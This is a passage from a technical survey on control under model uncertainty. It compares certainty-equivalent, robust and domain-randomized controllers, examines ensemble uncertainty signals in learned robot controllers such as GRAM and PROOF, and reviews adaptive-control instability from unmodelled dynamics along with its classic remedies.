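Although the certainty-equivalent controller achieves the faster rate, the estimate must be much more accurate before Mania and colleagues can guarantee that this controller stabilises the system. Their bound also depends on high powers of quantities that describe how hard the system is to control. They conclude that robustness matters when uncertainty is moderate, citing experiments by Dean and colleagues in which ignoring the uncertainty often produced an unstable system.

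Those experiments also included a robust controller that constrained only stability and did not guard its performance against model error. It did better than the fully robust design when errors were small. Mania and colleagues explain that the stability constraint no longer affects the solution at that point, so the design reduces to certainty equivalence. An engineer who uses this controller therefore does not have to decide when to switch from a robust design to certainty equivalence.

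The difference in rates also matters when the controller has to learn while it works. Suppose it adds random noise of variance s² to its inputs for T steps. The noise adds about Ts² to the total loss, and the estimation error is about 1/(s√T). If the loss per step from estimation error is proportional to that error, the best choice of s gives a total loss of order T^(2/3). If it is proportional to the square of the error, the best total is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. For a million steps, the two totals are about 10,000 and 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

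### Three designs from one estimate

The two earlier bounds left open whether robust control is really slower or only harder to analyse. Fujinami and colleagues compare three designs that start from the same least-squares estimate θ̂. Certainty equivalence uses the best gain for θ̂. The other two also use a confidence ellipsoid, which contains the true parameters with probability at least 1 − δ once N is large enough:

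(θ − θ̂)ᵀ(N·F̂)(θ − θ̂) ≤ 16(d + log(2/δ)).

Here d is the number of unknown parameters, and F̂ estimates FI, the Fisher information from one experiment. The ellipsoid is long in directions where the experiments provide little information.

The robust design minimises the largest excess cost over the ellipsoid, a criterion called minimax regret. Fujinami and colleagues acknowledge that robust control more often minimises the largest cost itself. The third design, domain randomization, minimises the average cost over contexts drawn uniformly from the ellipsoid.

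For the scalar example, suppose that the estimate is 1.01 and the confidence interval runs from 0.96 to 1.06. The table gives the resulting gains and their costs for two possible true values of a:

| Design | Gain | Cost if a = 1.05 | Cost if a = 0.96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalence | 0.042 | infinite | 18 |
| Average over the interval | 0.082 | 123 | 34 |
| Smallest worst regret | 0.088 | 117 | 37 |
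| Smallest worst cost | 0.124 | 115 | 54 |
| Best gain for the true a | 0.106 or 0.011 | 112 | 11 |

Averaging produces a fairly cautious gain because the average is infinite if the gain leaves any range of systems unstable, so the gain has to stabilise every system in the interval. This protection is wasteful if the true a is 0.96, because the system would then settle without any control.

### The leading terms

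For large N, the proved bounds depend on two matrices. One is FI. The other, H, measures how much an error in each direction of parameter space costs. If e = θ̂ − θ* is small, the excess cost of certainty equivalence is about eᵀHe. The covariance of e is about FI⁻¹/N, so the average excess cost is about

tr(H·FI⁻¹)/N,

where the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's eigenvalues. An eigenvalue of H·FI⁻¹ is large when errors in some direction are both expensive and hard to remove with data.

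For robust control, the leading term is

d‖H·FI⁻¹‖/N.

The norm ‖·‖ measures the potential loss in the worst direction, and the factor d appears because the ellipsoid's squared radius grows with the number of parameters. Suppose H·FI⁻¹ is symmetric with eigenvalues 8, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. The trace is 10, while the robust term is 4 × 8 = 32. If all four eigenvalues were 2.5, both terms would be 10. The robust term is therefore largest relative to the trace when most of the potential loss comes from a single direction.

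Domain randomization uses the same ellipsoid as robust control, but its leading term matches that of certainty equivalence up to a constant. A uniform distribution over a d-dimensional ellipsoid has a variance in each direction equal to the squared radius divided by d + 2. Dividing by d + 2 cancels the growth of the ellipsoid with d.

The result depends on the sampling distribution narrowing as data accumulate, because the bound contains the term 2tr(VH), where V is the covariance of that distribution. In ordinary domain randomization, an engineer may choose a fixed range of masses and frictions. V then stays the same, and the bound does not approach zero however much data she collects.

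Fujinami and colleagues also prove that, for any method of turning the data into a controller, some system close to the true one has an average excess cost of at least one eighth of tr(H·FI⁻¹)/N. Certainty equivalence and domain randomization therefore have the best possible rate up to a constant factor. The lower bound assumes that the true system is stable without control, and the system in the scalar example is not.

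The proved results for the three designs are as follows, where P is the matrix that gives the cost of a deviation from now on under the best controller:

| Design | Leading term | Constant in front | Burn-in grows with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalence | tr(H·FI⁻¹)/N | 4 | ‖P‖¹⁰ |
| Domain randomization | tr(H·FI⁻¹)/N | 40 | ‖P‖¹¹, and a power of ‖B‖ if that exceeds 1 |
| Robust control | d‖H·FI⁻¹‖/N | 64 | ‖P‖⁴ or 1/r², whichever is larger |

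The table omits terms that depend on the confidence level, terms that vanish faster than 1/N, and the burn-in factors that all three designs share.

### Is the robust penalty real?

The robust bound falls as 1/N, so robustness does not inherently require the 1/√N rate in the earlier bound. But all the table's entries are upper bounds, and a larger upper bound does not prove worse performance. Fujinami and colleagues conjecture that robust control really is slower than the other two by the ratio of the leading terms, and say that proving this would require a lower bound for robust control.

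The conjecture looks doubtful for the minimax-regret controller. When the ellipsoid is small, the best gains for the systems inside it are spread almost symmetrically around the certainty-equivalent gain. Moving the gain away from this centre reduces the regret for systems on one side but increases it for those on the other, so the worst-case regret is smallest very close to the centre. As data accumulate and the ellipsoid shrinks, the robust controller should therefore become almost identical to the certainty-equivalent one.

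The scalar example behaves this way. If the interval is ten times narrower, from 1.005 to 1.015, the minimax-regret gain is 0.0433, compared with 0.0425 for certainty equivalence. The gain that minimises the worst cost is 0.0491, because it is still chosen for the largest a in the interval. A lasting penalty is therefore plausible when the controller minimises the worst cost, which is the more common kind of robust control. For minimax regret, the larger term probably comes from the proof, which bounds the controller's excess cost on the true system by its worst excess cost anywhere in the ellipsoid.

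### Burn-in

Robust control can need less data at the start because it can stabilise the system without an accurate estimate, as long as one gain stabilises every system in the uncertainty set. Its burn-in depends on a radius r that describes how large this set can be. Roughly, any set of systems within a distance r of the true one must contain a system whose best gain stabilises all the others.

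In the scalar example, a general theorem guarantees this only for r = 2 × 10⁻¹³. A direct check gives r = 0.75, because the best gain for the largest a in any interval between 0.3 and 1.8 stabilises every other system in that interval. The factor 1/r² is then about 2 instead of more than 10²⁵, so ‖P‖⁴ determines the robust burn-in. With P = 112, that is about 1.6 × 10⁸, compared with 3 × 10²⁰ for certainty equivalence and 4 × 10²² for domain randomization.

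None of these numbers is a realistic sample size. The proof for certainty equivalence requires a parameter error below 1/(256‖P‖⁵), which is again about 2 × 10⁻¹³, but an estimate of a that is 0.03 too low still gives a stable system. Fujinami and colleagues stress that their burn-in conditions are sufficient but not necessary. An engineer deciding whether to drop caution would learn more from simulating the certainty-equivalent gain on systems drawn from her confidence set than from these bounds.

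The proved burn-in for domain randomization is the longest of the three, but Fujinami and colleagues conjecture that the true burn-in lies between those of robust control and certainty equivalence. They could not prove this because they could not rule out that, with a wide distribution, the controller performs very badly near the true system and offsets this with good performance elsewhere.

### The experiments

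The main experiment used a slightly unstable system with three states, three inputs and 18 unknown matrix entries. Across 500 repetitions, domain randomization and robust control both needed fewer experiments than certainty equivalence to stabilize the system. With more data, domain randomization improved faster than robust control and eventually matched certainty equivalence.

This supports the conjecture about burn-in for one system. It is weaker evidence that robust control is inherently slower, because the program approximated the worst case with 30 points sampled from the ellipsoid. Thirty random points in 18 dimensions are unlikely to be balanced around the centre, and that alone could keep the robust gain away from the certainty-equivalent one.

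In a second experiment, the controllers had to keep a simulated pendulum upright, with its mass, length and gravity unknown. Domain randomization again did better than certainty equivalence with little data, and the two converged at about the same rate. The test did not include a robust controller. Domain randomization sampled parameters from a sphere of radius 2/N, where N is the number of recorded runs, so the sphere shrank faster than the usual 1/√N estimation error. With enough runs, such a sphere can exclude the true parameters, so the test provides little evidence about averaging over a proper confidence set.

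### Computing the averaging controller

Domain randomization has a practical advantage over robust control because an engineer can optimise the average by gradient descent. Fujinami and colleagues' 2025 algorithm starts from the certainty-equivalent gain and, at each step, uses only the sampled systems that the current gain stabilises. They had no proof that it converges.

Later work supplies part of the missing theory. *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2025) proves that gradient descent reaches the best fixed gain if the sampled systems are similar enough. This condition is easiest to meet when the ellipsoid is small, which is also when the engineer least needs domain randomization. *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (2026) offers another algorithm, which combines the improvements computed for each sampled system into one weighted update.

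Sometimes no fixed gain on the current state works. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization*, consider x⁺ = ax + u, where a is either 1.1 or −1.1. No such gain stabilises both systems, but setting u to −0.21 times the previous state does. Successive states tend to have the same sign if a is positive and to alternate if it is negative, so the controller can use the previous state to choose which way to push without estimating a.

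Linear memory of this kind can't stabilize the earlier system x⁺ = 1.5x + bu, where b is 1 or −1. Stability requires b times the sum of the gains to be below −0.5, and no fixed set of gains can satisfy this for both signs of b, so the system needs a nonlinear rule. The 2026 paper notes that if the policy may depend on history in any way, the problem becomes similar to dual control and is generally intractable.

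### Hard limits and single attempts

The 1/N rate depends on a smooth cost, so that small errors do very little harm. Fujinami and colleagues say the least-squares analysis extends to nonlinear systems, but smoothness is still essential. In the peg task, though, a tiny error in the estimate of the peg's size can determine whether the peg goes into the hole.

Hard safety constraints change the answer, because the margin they require shrinks as 1/√N with N samples but never reaches zero. Suppose an engineer estimates a car's stopping distance with a normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 1 m. If the car starts to brake at exactly the estimated distance, it stops too late half the time. A hundred times as much data reduces the typical overshoot to a tenth, but the car still overshoots half the time. Braking 1.64 m earlier lowers the chance of overshooting to 5%, and with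 the extra data a margin of 0.16 m is enough.

The theorems also assume that the engineer can run many experiments without penalty before deploying the controller. The long-run average is unaffected by anything that happens in the first few seconds of use. A robot with only one attempt at inserting a peg can't run those experiments, and it has no later performance to make up for an early failure.

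Finally, N counts only experiments that excite every parameter. If the car only brakes lightly, FI stays zero in the direction of friction no matter how many times it brakes, so FI⁻¹ doesn't exist and the bounds don't apply.

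## Whether a learned measure of uncertainty can be trusted

When the data contain no information about a parameter, the matrix P in recursive least squares stays large in that direction, which shows that the estimate is uncertain. A neural network that infers the context has no such matrix, so designers often train several networks for the same task and use the differences between their outputs as the measure of uncertainty. SIRSA does this with four networks. The controller then acts cautiously only where the outputs differ, which is a mistake if the networks can all produce similar values that the data don't support.

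### Agreement on the average

In SIRSA's peg task, the peg's size lies between 0.0125 and 0.0225. Suppose every size in this range is equally likely and the history h contains no clue to the true size c. If a network outputs f(h), its expected squared error is

E[(f(h) − c)² | h] = (f(h) − E[c | h])² + Var(c | h).

Training can reduce only the first term, so all well-trained networks will output the average size, 0.0175, and the spread of their outputs will shrink towards zero. The true standard deviation, 0.01/√12 or 0.0029, stays in the training loss as the second term but doesn't affect the output.

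This is a deduction from the loss function, not a result that Xie and colleagues report. If it describes their trained networks, the updating rule that lets SIRSA recover from a wrong initial set can also make it discard a correct one. Suppose the near hole takes pegs up to 0.018, so 55% of pegs fit. With the invented returns used earlier (40 for a fit in the near box and 25 for the far box), the near box has an average return of 22 and a CVaR of only 4 at α = ½, so the far box is better on both criteria. But after one step, the identifier replaces the initial set with 0.0175 ± 0. All 50 contexts drawn from the new set fit the near hole, so the CVaR update favours the near box at any α, and the arm fails 45% of the time.

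The published scores suggest that the spread did not vanish completely. If all 50 draws were identical, α would hardly matter, but in Minitaur, SIRSA's worst-case returns at α = 1 and α = 0.75 differed by nearly three standard errors. Some of this difference may be chance, since it is the largest of the 12 gaps between α = 1 and a lower setting. Networks can also produce different outputs because their training was imperfect.

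A direct check would compare the width of the inferred sets with the identifier's error. Xie and colleagues report only the error, which is 0.071 for the obstacle's size and 0.035 for the speed in the two simplified obstacle tasks. The obstacle sizes span a range of only 0.05, so the errors must be on a different scale.

### Why more training doesn't help

In *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021), Osband, Wen and colleagues explain the distinction with a drawing that could be a rabbit or a duck. A network that gives each answer 50% may have learned that people are evenly split, or it may have seen too little data. They propose a network with an extra random input. If its output varies with that input, more training data might settle the question. If the drawing is ambiguous, the output should stay at 50% for every random input.

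The peg's size is like the ambiguous drawing. In training, the same history occurs with both small and large pegs, and more training runs would only confirm this. The peg in the gripper has one definite size, so the arm's uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, but it can't be distinguished from chance in the identifier's training data.

*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Jain and Bates, 2025) proves that, for classifiers, the standard measure of epistemic uncertainty shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. Suppose a classifier must decide whether the peg is small or large, both are equally likely, and it has been trained on n runs with the same uninformative history. The paper's formula gives an epistemic uncertainty of about 0.72/n bits. After 1,000 runs this is 0.0007 bits, but the arm's actual uncertainty about the peg's size is still one bit.

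They also show that ensembles capture only the part of this small quantity that comes from randomness in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. That part was the larger one in their experiments, which helps explain why ensembles often work well for their usual purpose.

Bigger ensembles do not solve the problem either. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) notes that even an infinitely large ensemble does not converge to the true Bayesian belief. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) finds that if each member is itself an average of several networks, the disagreement between members vanishes as the number of networks per member grows. If each member averages 16 independent networks, for example, the spread is a quarter of what it would be with single networks. Averaging still helps the estimate itself, because the squared error of the average output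 is never higher than the networks' average squared error.

### Unfamiliar inputs

Disagreement between the networks is better suited to detecting inputs unlike those in training. Training makes the networks agree on familiar inputs, but their outputs can differ elsewhere. CARL relied on this when it drove cars wider than any it had trained with.

However, nothing forces an ensemble's outputs to differ on unfamiliar inputs. For example, *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) fits an ensemble to 11 points on a line, all with the value zero except the last. The networks fit the points exactly and agree almost everywhere else too. Training each network on a different resampling of the data makes them disagree beyond the nonzero point, but hardly at all on the other side, where every resampled value is zero.

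One remedy is to add a different fixed random function to each network. Training adjusts the rest of the network to cancel this function where there are data, but the networks still differ where there are none. Osband and colleagues build such a function into their random-input network.

A test in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (August 2026) suggests that ensemble disagreement tracks prediction error less well where it would be most useful to a controller. The correlation between disagreement and the actual error in predicting a system's future was 0.678 when the actions came from the policy for the task, but 0.027 when they were random. The correlation fell as either the starting situations or the actions moved away from the training data. Combining disagreement with a score for closeness to the training data ranked the errors better than disagreement alone.

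### Predicting a distribution

The simplest way to expose the missing variance is to make the network output it. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, train each network to output a mean μ and a standard deviation σ by minimising

log σ + (c − μ)²/(2σ²).

A large σ reduces the cost of an error but raises the first term. For a given history, the average loss is lowest when μ is the average context and σ² is the actual variance around it. For the peg, the ideal output is 0.0175 ± 0.0029. In an ensemble of such networks, the total variance is

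(average of the networks' σ²) + (variance of their μ).

The first part covers what the history leaves undetermined, and the second covers disagreement between the networks. SIRSA's identifier calculates only the second.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues compared two ways of estimating uncertainty on ordinary prediction tasks. In one test, intervals meant to contain 80% of the observations contained only about 20% when they were calculated from the spread of networks trained to minimize squared error. Intervals calculated from the learned variance contained roughly the intended share.

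Squared error is still common in robotics. *FT-WBC* (2026), a controller for legged robots with an arm, uses it to train the modules that infer hidden parameters. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) trains its context encoder the same way. A separate ensemble predicts the robot's next state, and the variance of its predictions discourages the policy from exploiting regions that the model describes poorly.

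A learned mean and variance can still misrepresent the uncertainty. A bell curve fitted to the peg sizes puts about 8% of its probability outside the possible range. If pegs came in only two sizes, the curve would be centred on a size that no peg has. A designer can instead train the network to output quantiles, using an error that penalises low and high guesses unequally. For the 90% quantile, this error penalises a guess that is too low nine times as much as one that is too high by the same amount. The ideal 10% and 90% quantiles of the peg sizes are 0.0135 and 0.0215.

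Giving each parameter its own range also loses information about how the parameters are related. In the earlier example where feedback hid b, the data determined a − b/3 exactly, but separate ranges for a and b would include combinations that the data rule out.

### Explicit beliefs and held-out environments

An explicit belief avoids these problems by applying Bayes' rule to a set of candidate contexts. In the peg task, the weights soon concentrate on the contexts with the correct step size. The predicted arm movements are the same for every peg size, so the relative weights of the peg sizes don't change and the standard deviation of peg size remains 0.0029.

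The drawback, as in dual control, is the computation required. Sampling reduces the number of candidates, but each one still needs a prediction. Xie and colleagues mention learned policies that take a belief about the context as input, and note that these maximise the average return rather than a risk-sensitive one.

The designer can check the range, however it was produced, in environments that she kept out of training. Suppose she runs the identifier in 99 such environments and records one error from each. If a new environment comes from the same distribution, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it has a 10% chance of exceeding the 90th smallest recorded error. For the peg, that recorded error would be about 0.0045, which gives a calibrated range of 0.0130 to 0.0220. She must count environments rather than time steps, because all 50 steps of a run involve the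 same peg.

This calibration holds only on average. Suppose a camera gives an exact measurement of the peg in half of the environments. A single margin of 0.004 then covers 90% of all pegs but only 80% of the unmeasured ones, and it is wider than necessary for the measured ones. The designer could calibrate the two groups separately, or scale each margin by a width that the network predicts. SIRSA's spread would be a poor choice of width if it were near zero for unmeasured pegs.

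Xie and colleagues do not report how often the true context fell inside the sets that SIRSA inferred, although this is easy to check in a simulator, where the true context is known.

### GRAM: from variance to a robust mode

*GRAM*, by Queeney, Cai and colleagues, uses a variance signal to detect unfamiliar conditions and responds with behaviour the policy learned under attack from an adversary. It starts from the same teacher–student training as rapid motor adaptation. GRAM's 26 context numbers describe friction, added mass, the strength of 12 motors and errors in 12 joint angles. The student infers an eight-number encoding of them from the last 16 steps, about a third of a second.

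The student uses the random-input design of Osband and colleagues:

φ(h, ξ) = φ_base(h) + φ_extra(h, ξ),

where ξ is the random input. At each step, the robot evaluates the network for eight values of ξ and calculates the mean μ̂ and the total variance v of the resulting encodings. The policy then receives

z = wμ̂ + (1 − w)z_rob, with w = exp(−β max(v − δ, 0)).

The encoding z_rob consists of eight zeros and selects the robust behaviour. When v is at most δ, w is 1 and the policy uses the inferred encoding. As v rises above δ, w falls and z moves towards z_rob.

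After training, Queeney and colleagues set the two constants from the variances that the network produces in familiar conditions. They set δ to the level that v exceeds on 10% of familiar steps, so the robot moves at least slightly towards the robust mode on about a tenth of them. They then choose β so that w is 0.01 at the level that v exceeds on 1% of familiar steps. Halfway between the two levels, w is 0.1.

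The policy learns both modes together. It receives the teacher's encoding in some of the simulated environments and z_rob in the others, where an adversary also pushes the robot 5% of the time, eventually hard enough to change its speed by 1 m/s. The environments swap roles after each round of data collection, so one run can contain both kinds of training. The policy never trains on blends of the two encodings, although it may receive them when deployed.

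The student's training still minimises squared error, so GRAM does not solve the peg problem. The switch protects the robot only from conditions that produce unfamiliar histories.

### Joint training and the switch

Queeney and colleagues trained every method on flat, solid ground with at most 3 kg of added mass, and tested it on a simulated quadruped. The moderately novel conditions were 6 kg of added mass, a 5° incline, terrain with 5 cm of roughness, and a frozen back hip. The very novel ones were 9 kg, a 10° incline, 10 cm of roughness, and a frozen joint chosen at random. The scores measure how well the robot followed speed commands, on a scale from 0 to 1:

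| Method | Familiar | Moderately novel | Very novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Adaptation alone | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Robust training alone | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Domain randomization | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.43 |
| GRAM without the switch | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| GRAM with separate runs for each kind of training | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| Two separate policies and an uncertainty threshold | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.41 |

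GRAM comes within 0.02 of the best baseline in familiar and very novel conditions, and beats all three baselines in moderately novel ones. No baseline does well in all three conditions. Adaptation alone beats robust training alone by 0.07 in familiar conditions but trails it by 0.17 in very novel ones.

Most of this gain comes from joint training, since the version without the switch already scores 0.13 more than adaptation alone in very novel conditions. Adding the switch contributes another 0.03, which could be chance because the reported error margins are 0.01 for GRAM and 0.02 for the version without the switch. In the other two columns, the version without the switch scores 0.01 higher than GRAM.

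The version with two policies relies most on the uncertainty signal. If the threshold had reliably selected the robust policy in very novel conditions, the score should have been close to 0.59, but it was 0.41, no better than adaptation alone. The signal may have been too weak or too late, or the robot may have stumbled while switching policies. Queeney and colleagues observe that uncertainty was high only at certain moments in unfamiliar environments, which would make the controller switch often.

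Mixing the two kinds of training within a run seems to matter more. When each run used only one kind, the score in very novel conditions fell from 0.58 to 0.46. Mixed runs plausibly make the adaptive mode more robust, with or without a switch, because it has to recover from awkward positions in which the adversary has left the robot.

The evidence that the variance detects unfamiliarity is better. Queeney and colleagues retrained GRAM with added masses of up to 9 kg. The variance then stayed low for heavy loads, and GRAM performed much like adaptation alone. When GRAM was trained on the original, narrower range, the variance rose for the same loads and GRAM performed much like robust training alone. The variance therefore changed with the training data, as a measure of unfamiliarity should, although the ablation shows little benefit from acting on it.

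### Trials on the robot

Queeney and colleagues then ran the policies on a real quadruped, a Unitree Go2, which had to walk 6 m. In four moderate scenarios, all three methods succeeded in all 20 trials. GRAM took 8.2 seconds on average, robust training alone 8.7, and adaptation alone 9.4. Adaptation alone was the slowest even on ordinary ground, where it had scored highest in simulation. The real robot apparently differed enough from the simulator to fall slightly outside the training conditions.

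The three harder scenarios separated the methods:

| Scenario | GRAM | Robust training alone | Adaptation alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 kg load | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Slippery surface | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Ramp onto foam | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Total | 15 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 2 of 15 |

With adaptation alone, many of the failures happened when conditions changed during the trial, such as when the robot first stepped onto the foam. The policy with only robust training got stuck because its gait was wide and cautious.

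The difference between 15 successes and 2 is far too large to be due to chance, but the difference between 15 and 12 could be. If the two methods were equally good and had three failures between them, all three would fall on the robust method about one time in nine. Queeney and colleagues did not run the version without the switch on the robot, so the trials support GRAM as a whole but do not show that its uncertainty signal was responsible for its success.

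### A gate for a failing camera

*PROOF* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a later experiment, isolates a signal of this kind somewhat better. It also uses a Go2, but the uncertainty concerns the robot's camera instead of its dynamics. A network infers the shape of the terrain from depth images and outputs a mean and a variance. It is trained with essentially the loss that Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend. If the image becomes unusable, a gate replaces the terrain encoding with zeros, and the robot walks using only its internal sensors.

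The gate is a second network that receives the variance as one of its inputs. Wang and colleagues trained it on images they had deliberately corrupted and labelled. Unlike GRAM's switch, it is either fully open or fully closed, because the walking policy never trained with a partly open gate. It opens when its score reaches 0.8 and closes when the score drops below 0.5, so small fluctuations do not make it switch back and forth.

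In one example, the variance rose while the robot was jumping over a gap and dropped after the robot landed. The image was intact, but the edges of the gap had left the camera's view. The variance was therefore high in a familiar situation where information was missing. The spread between the predictions of networks trained with squared error would not necessarily be high in such a case. Wang and colleagues caution that the variance is a relative signal, not a calibrated measure of error.

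They tested the fallback in simulation with strongly corrupted images on five kinds of terrain. A policy that had never practised walking without the camera failed every trial. One that had practised, but lacked the learned variance and the gate, succeeded in 85% of trials on average, compared with 99% for the full method. Practice again accounts for most of the gain, but the variance and the gate together cut the failure rate from 15% to about 1%. This benefit is much clearer than that of the switch in GRAM's ablation.

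That test used stronger versions of the corruptions in training. Wang and colleagues also tried the gate on two new patterns, stripes and elliptical patches. The gate still ranked corrupted images almost perfectly against clean ones. But with a fixed threshold of 0.5, it missed 24% of the corrupted images, compared with 3% for the patterns it had trained on. A different threshold would have caught more of them, but a designer would have needed examples of the new patterns to choose it.

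On the real robot, 173 of 180 trials with corrupted images succeeded. Five of the seven failures involved artificial motion blur on stairs, a kind of corruption that was not included in the gate's training.

### Choosing the level of caution from results

A controller can also adjust its caution without measuring uncertainty. In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Zeng and Dixit (2025) train a family of policies with different CVaR settings. A bandit algorithm then selects among them using only the returns from completed runs, dividing its trials between trying each policy and repeating the best so far. They report nearly twice the average and worst-case performance of other methods in unfamiliar environments. On unknown terrain, the algorithm found the best policy within two minutes.

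This avoids the problem of false agreement, because a policy that keeps failing gets low returns however confident its estimates are. But the robot has to survive enough runs to compare the policies. Two minutes of stumbling may be acceptable for a quadruped, but the peg-inserting arm has only one attempt, so there are no earlier returns to use in choosing a policy.

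## When the model is wrong or the system changes

A controller can measure its uncertainty about every parameter correctly and still fail because its model leaves something out. For example, if a car's model omits the slope of the road, narrowing the range of friction values won't fix the omission. The true values can also change after the controller has measured them. Engineers have long seen both problems in adaptive controllers, which adjust their own settings while they operate.

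### A gain that never stops rising

Stability proofs for adaptive controllers in the late 1970s assumed that the designer knew the system's relative degree, which is roughly how gradually its output responds to a sudden change of input. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1983) showed what can happen when that assumption is false.

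In their main example, the designer believes that the system to be controlled, called the plant, is

dy/dt = −y + 2u.

The controller applies u = k_r·r − K·y, where r is the command and K is the feedback gain. It should make y follow a reference output y_m, which approaches the command three times as fast as the plant would on its own. A designer who knew the plant would set K = 1 and k_r = 1.5. The adaptive controller starts from other values and corrects them using the error e = y − y_m:

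dK/dt = y·e and dk_r/dt = −r·e.

On the assumed plant this works, and the proof is short. Let

V = e²/2 + (K − 1)² + (k_r − 1.5)².

Substituting the equations above gives dV/dt = −3e², so V never grows and both gains stay bounded. If the command is bounded, the error goes to zero.

The real plant also contains fast dynamics that the designer neglected. With s standing for differentiation with respect to time, it is

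y = [2/(s + 1)] × [229/(s² + 30s + 229)] u.

The second factor settles about 15 times faster than the first, so a slow test would hardly reveal it, but it changes which gains are safe. On the assumed plant, deviations die away at the rate 1 + 2K, so a larger K is always safe. On the real plant, the loop has the characteristic polynomial s³ + 31s² + 259s + 229 + 458K. By a standard stability test, 31 × 259 must exceed 229 + 458K, so the loop becomes unstable once K passes about 17.

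The simplest of their simulations shows how K gets there. The command is zero, so y_m is zero too, and a constant disturbance d = 3 is added to the plant's output. The controller measures z = y + d and uses it both as the output and as the error. The update becomes

dK/dt = z².

A square is never negative, so K can only rise. The failure then develops in four steps:

1. Feedback reduces the measured output to 3/(1 + 2K), but never to zero.
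2. The update raises K because an error remains.
3. The higher gain makes the error smaller, which slows the rise without stopping it.
4. When K passes 17, the neglected dynamics delay each correction so much that it reinforces the error, and the output oscillates with growing amplitude.

Under these equations, the loop becomes unstable about 13 minutes after starting at K = 0.65. Halving the disturbance would quadruple that time. If the designer had left K at 0.65, the measured output would have stayed at 1.3, so control would have been poor but the loop would have remained stable.

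Rohrs and colleagues ran several combinations of command and disturbance on this plant:

| Command | Disturbance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | none | output and gains grow until the loop is unstable |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | none | no instability |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | unstable |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | output seems to settle, but K drifts until the loop is unstable |
| 0 | 3 | output settles for a long time, then the loop becomes unstable |

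At 16.1 radians per second, the real plant lags half a cycle behind its input, so a correction at that frequency pushes in the wrong direction. At 8 radians per second, the lag is smaller and this reversal doesn't occur. The disturbance still causes drift because it appears in both y and e, so their product contains its square. The constant command of 2 does little to prevent the drift because it fixes only one combination of the gains, and K and k_r can rise together while the average output stays correct.

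Designers can limit the command, but they can't choose the disturbances, which can also cause instability. A command at exactly the critical frequency is arguably contrived. Rohrs and colleagues chose its large amplitude to make the instability appear within a reasonable simulation time, and they accept that limits on the command would alleviate the problem. In another run, the neglected dynamics were slower and less damped, which lowers the limit on K from 17 to about 4. A disturbance of 0.1 sin 8t then caused instability in about the same time as one five times larger had on the original plant.

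They also report similar results for discrete-time methods, including Åström and Wittenmark's self-tuning regulator. Liu's theorem about that regulator avoids the problem by assuming a known bound on the model's order.

Rohrs and colleagues concluded that the algorithms of the time could not be used with confidence in practice. The journal version (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985) kept the same title and appeared with a commentary by Åström and an editor's note about the years of discussion the work had provoked.

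### Four changes to the update

*A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* describes two responses. Some researchers kept the update and required persistently exciting commands, which leave no combination of gains free to drift. Others changed the update. We can compare four common changes on the constant-disturbance example.

A dead zone stops the update when the error is small. With a threshold of Φ = 0.5, K stays fixed whenever |e| ≤ 0.5, because noise or a disturbance could explain such an error. *Contraction Metrics in Adaptive Nonlinear Control* (2019) proves for its own controller that the system converges to the dead zone. The dead zone reduces accuracy because the controller no longer corrects errors inside it, even when better gains would remove them. The designer also needs to know how large the disturbance can be, as in set-membership identification.

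Leakage continually pulls the gain back towards a starting value K₀:

dK/dt = z·e − σ(K − K₀).

The pull grows with the distance from K₀, so it can balance a steady upward drift. It works like regularisation in machine learning, which penalises large parameters. But leakage also pulls correct gains towards K₀. If the right value is K = 1 and K₀ is 0.65, the controller has to keep making errors to hold K near 1, and K gradually drifts back towards 0.65 when the errors stop.

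Projection stops the gain at the edge of a range chosen in advance, which is the most direct protection if every gain in that range is safe on the real plant. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues use a smooth form of projection for robustness to unmodelled dynamics in linear plants whose states can all be measured. Part of their argument is that the properties of a linear system apply once the adapted parameter is on the boundary. But the designer still has to determine which range is safe. A designer who trusted the first-order model might allow K to rise to 50, since that model is stable at every value up to there, and the real loop would fail at 17 as before. Even within a correct range, gains that are safe when held constant can cause instability if the controller changes them fast enough.

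Normalisation divides the update by a measure of signal size, for example

dK/dt = z·e/(1 + z²).

Normalization prevents large signals from causing violent changes in the gain. When z and e are both 10, it slows the update about a hundredfold. The drawback is slower adaptation when errors are largest. Normalization does almost nothing to stop slow drift, because the denominator is close to 1 when the signals are small. In the constant-disturbance example, it postpones the instability by about 16 seconds in 13 minutes.

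The table shows where K settles on these equations if a constant disturbance builds up slowly to 3 or to 30:

| Update | Disturbance of 3 | Disturbance of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | unstable | unstable |
| Dead zone, Φ = 0.5 | K = 2.5 | unstable |
| Leakage, σ = 0.1, K₀ = 0.65 | K = 2.8 | K = 13 |
| Projection, K ≤ 10 | K = 10 | K = 10 |
| Normalisation | unstable | unstable |

The ranking depends on the settings, since a wider dead zone would have withstood the larger disturbance and weaker leakage would not have. Designers can also combine the changes, for instance by using normalisation to limit the speed of adaptation and projection to limit its range.

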